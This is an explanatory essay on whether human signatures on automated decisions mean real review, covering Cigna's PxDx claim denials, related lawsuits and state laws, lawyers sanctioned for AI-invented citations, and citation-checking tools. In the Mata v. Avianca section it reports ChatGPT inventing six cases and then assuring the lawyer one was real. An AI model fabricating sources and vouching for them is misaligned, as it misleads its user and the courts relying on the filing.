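Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code or appeal. The patient has already had the treatment, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill them for the refused amount. Cigna also said its medical directors review claims when the codes don't match and have no incentive to refuse them.

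The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's count. If it held in those two months, Cigna ran about five million claims through PxDx and refused 300,000. But the figure measures only how often the codes matched, not how many of the refusals were right.

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that involves no artificial intelligence or algorithm, and in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Most people would call a procedure for matching codes an algorithm, though it is much simpler than a language model. The distinction makes little difference to the doctor's signature, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't catch a mistake by either kind of software.

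Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals were unlikely to catch many mistakes. ProPublica later reported figures from a congressional committee chair on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private Medicare plans, mostly for people aged 65 and over. Members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and won about 80% of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong was probably lower than 80%, but the number of appeals is still a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

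### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The plaintiffs' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they used the software. Drozd rejected the idea that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

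That ruling concerned only whether the plaintiffs had a plausible claim, and Drozd dismissed other parts of the case. He also removed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

Later that month, the parties proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action finish in March 2027. The trial was set for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, some of which its lawyers selected with technology-assisted review.

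### California's clinician-only rule

A California law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Software may still approve requests on its own.

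The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI. It also covers reviews after treatment. Regulators can inspect the software and fine health plans that break the rules. When a plan refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

A rule that only clinicians may refuse care would not have stopped PxDx, because a doctor signed every batch. California already had such a rule. SB 1120's duty to review and consider the patient's own details is more useful, because that is hard to do in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time and does not make insurers record whether the reviewer opened the file. A clinician could spend 20 seconds on an AI-written summary, agree with its recommendation and claim to have considered everything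 required.

Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, call this problem the "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry that an AI summary can give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and the automation-bias trials support this concern. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI summary and a recommended denial, even if this saves less time.

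Reviewers could easily meet a minimum time requirement alone by leaving a file open. Regulators could learn more by having outside clinicians read a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed. They could also add test claims that the software wrongly marks for denial and count how many the reviewers approve. If the results were bad, the insurer's logs would help explain why by showing how long reviewers had and which records they opened.

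### Later rules

Arizona's law is stricter about signing refusals in batches. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to "individually review" each refusal based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 refusals with one click would clearly break that rule, but it might be hard to prosecute a director who signs them one at a time, spending ten seconds on each.

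*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists further restrictions, including an Alabama law that bars AI from being the sole decision-maker. Washington requires annual reports on denials made with AI's help, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, and from January 2027 Utah will make insurers publish how many requests they approve and refuse. Those figures could show that one insurer refuses far more requests than another, but not whether its doctors had read the files.

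State laws also leave out most US workers with insurance through their employer. These workers are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Federal law entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review, but regulators haven't said what that means when an insurer uses AI. KFF also describes a federal lawsuit against a large claims administrator accused of refusing claims in bulk without individual review. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

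### Court papers with invented cases

Lawyers' signatures came under similar scrutiny in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York. Mata was suing the airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied six cases that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had not read the cases, signed the brief.

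Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and when the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

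Other lawyers made the same mistake despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison (2025) |
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
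| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI (2026) |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 came from the United States. Between late December and early October, the database grew by about five cases a day. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, so the count doesn't show that the error rate is rising. It also omits invented cases that the court missed or didn't mention in a decision.

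These mistakes are at least fairly easy for others to find. The other side can look up every case and gains an advantage by exposing a fake one. But the opponent and the judge then have to do work that the signing lawyer skipped, and judges have complained that it distracts them from the case itself. A patient with a denial letter has less to work with, and may decide that a $350 bill isn't worth months of appeals.

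### The duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and courts can fine those who don't. The rule is decades old and applies in the same way whether a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the brief.

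The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract in a large set. The association expects lawyers to review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before filing court papers. This is sensible, since a single invented case can discredit a brief.

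Some courts have added their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had to ensure this, but an explicit statement may remind them to check and makes it harder to excuse not checking.

Proper checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a lawyer would need ten hours to write a brief with 30 citations, and AI reduces this to three. Confirming that a cited case exists takes two minutes, or an hour for all 30. Reading enough of a case to check that it supports the argument takes ten minutes, or five hours for all 30. A lawyer who does both saves only one hour.

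A lawyer who researches a brief without AI does most of this reading before writing. With AI, the finished brief comes first, and the reading seems optional. Under the association's opinion, lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for the reading, but those working for a fixed fee lose money on every additional hour.

### Research tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search their collections of real cases and write an answer based on what they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, on about 200 legal questions, many of them difficult or based on a false premise. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that didn't support their answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, which had no legal database, did so 43% of the time.

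Even the lower rate is a problem for a long brief. If a lawyer relies on ten answers and each has a 17% chance of a serious error, the chance that none has one is 0.83^10, or about 16%. At a 33% error rate, it is about 2%. The tools would probably make fewer errors on ordinary questions than on this difficult set, and they have changed since the test.

A newer comparison is more favourable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI scored three legal research products and ChatGPT on questions that lawyers also answered without AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the two tests can't show how much those tools improved. Current models are better still, but a lawyer whose tool is usually right has less reason to expect an error in any particular citation, and may be more likely to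 overlook the few that are wrong.

### Automated citation checking

Software can do some of the checking. Charlotin developed an automated reference checker called PelAIkan, and other companies sell similar products. Some checks are harder than others.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the case in a database | Cases that don't exist | Real cases that don't support the argument |
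| Search the case for the quotation | Invented quotations | Inaccurate descriptions without quotation marks |
| Look up later decisions | Cases that a higher court has overturned | A case that is still valid but irrelevant |
| Have a model compare the argument with the case | Some inaccurate descriptions | Misreadings that the model shares with the one that wrote the brief |

Checking that cited cases exist is cheap and reliable, and every firm should probably do it, but it doesn't catch real cases that are misrepresented. Charlotin's database records these separately from fabricated cases, which they can outnumber. In a British immigration case from November 2025, the tribunal found one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones, so software that only checked whether the cases existed would have found one of the five problems.

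In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. After learning of the problem, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. A program searching for false quotations would have flagged the original filing but missed the errors that remained in the correction. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had written an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not sanction the firm.

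Briefs also contain facts that can't be checked against a database of cases. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT, The Jerusalem Post reports in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A program or a colleague would have needed the trial record to catch the invention.

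### A signature at the last minute

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who files papers for colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but not on him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

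The outcome seems fair to the local lawyer, who had the least opportunity to catch the mistakes. But three lawyers were answerable to the court for the brief, and it still contained false citations. Fining him might have made local lawyers more careful, though it would also have made them answer for work that their colleagues can deliver minutes before a deadline. Courts or firms could address the cause more directly by requiring that local counsel receive a brief, with copies of the cited cases, at least a day before filing.

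### Volume, incentives, tools and time

Volume only partly explains these failures. Cigna's doctors had far too many claims to read in the time they spent, and more reviewers would have helped. More reviewers would have made little difference in *Mata*, where LoDuca had only a few cases to look up and could have discovered the problem in an hour.

Incentives were stronger at Cigna, where managers tracked how many claims doctors cleared, refusing a claim saved money, and few patients appealed. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and not to its own profits, but lower costs also make an insurer more attractive to employers. Lawyers have good reasons to be careful, since a false citation can damage their reputation and their client's case. But a $3,000 fine is less than eight hours' billing at $400 an hour, and a lawyer in a hurry may not expect to be caught.

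Some reviewers also lacked the means to check. Schwartz's firm subscribed to a research service with limited access to federal cases, so he couldn't easily look up what ChatGPT had given him. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent to them for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. Longer reviews won't do much good until such reviewers have better access to records.

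The local lawyer in Delaware apparently needed only more time. Making the signer legally responsible is supposed to encourage care, and it does give a victim someone to blame. But it can't produce a careful review when the signer has no chance to do one, and the organisation that sets the deadline or daily quota may escape the consequences.

### Garfield.Law

In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a law firm built around AI that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system writes letters demanding payment, prepares court forms and guides the client through the small claims process up to the trial.

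The system is not allowed to propose case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for language models. It also needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms.

Banning case law prevents the citation errors that have embarrassed many other lawyers. The remaining facts, such as the amount owed and the invoice date, are easy to check against the client's documents. The client also knows them and can correct a wrong figure before the letter goes out. The solicitor's attention is most valuable for catching missed legal deadlines and unsuitable claims, which a client may not notice.

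At launch, co-founder Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, said he was checking every output and planned to move to sampling as the business grew. The firm's prices help to explain that plan. It advertised a polite reminder letter for £2. If a solicitor's time costs £120 an hour, that pays for one minute, before any other expense. A claim form at £50 pays for 25 minutes, so the firm could afford to keep checking every form even after it starts sampling letters.

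Sampling suits the reminders much better than the court forms. Suppose the system sends 2,000 letters a month and a solicitor reads 100 of them at random. If 1% of the letters contain a serious error, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. Most mistakes in a reminder would cause embarrassment or an argument that the client can settle with a second letter. A defective court claim could prevent the client from recovering the debt, and the solicitor has to find the defect before filing the claim.
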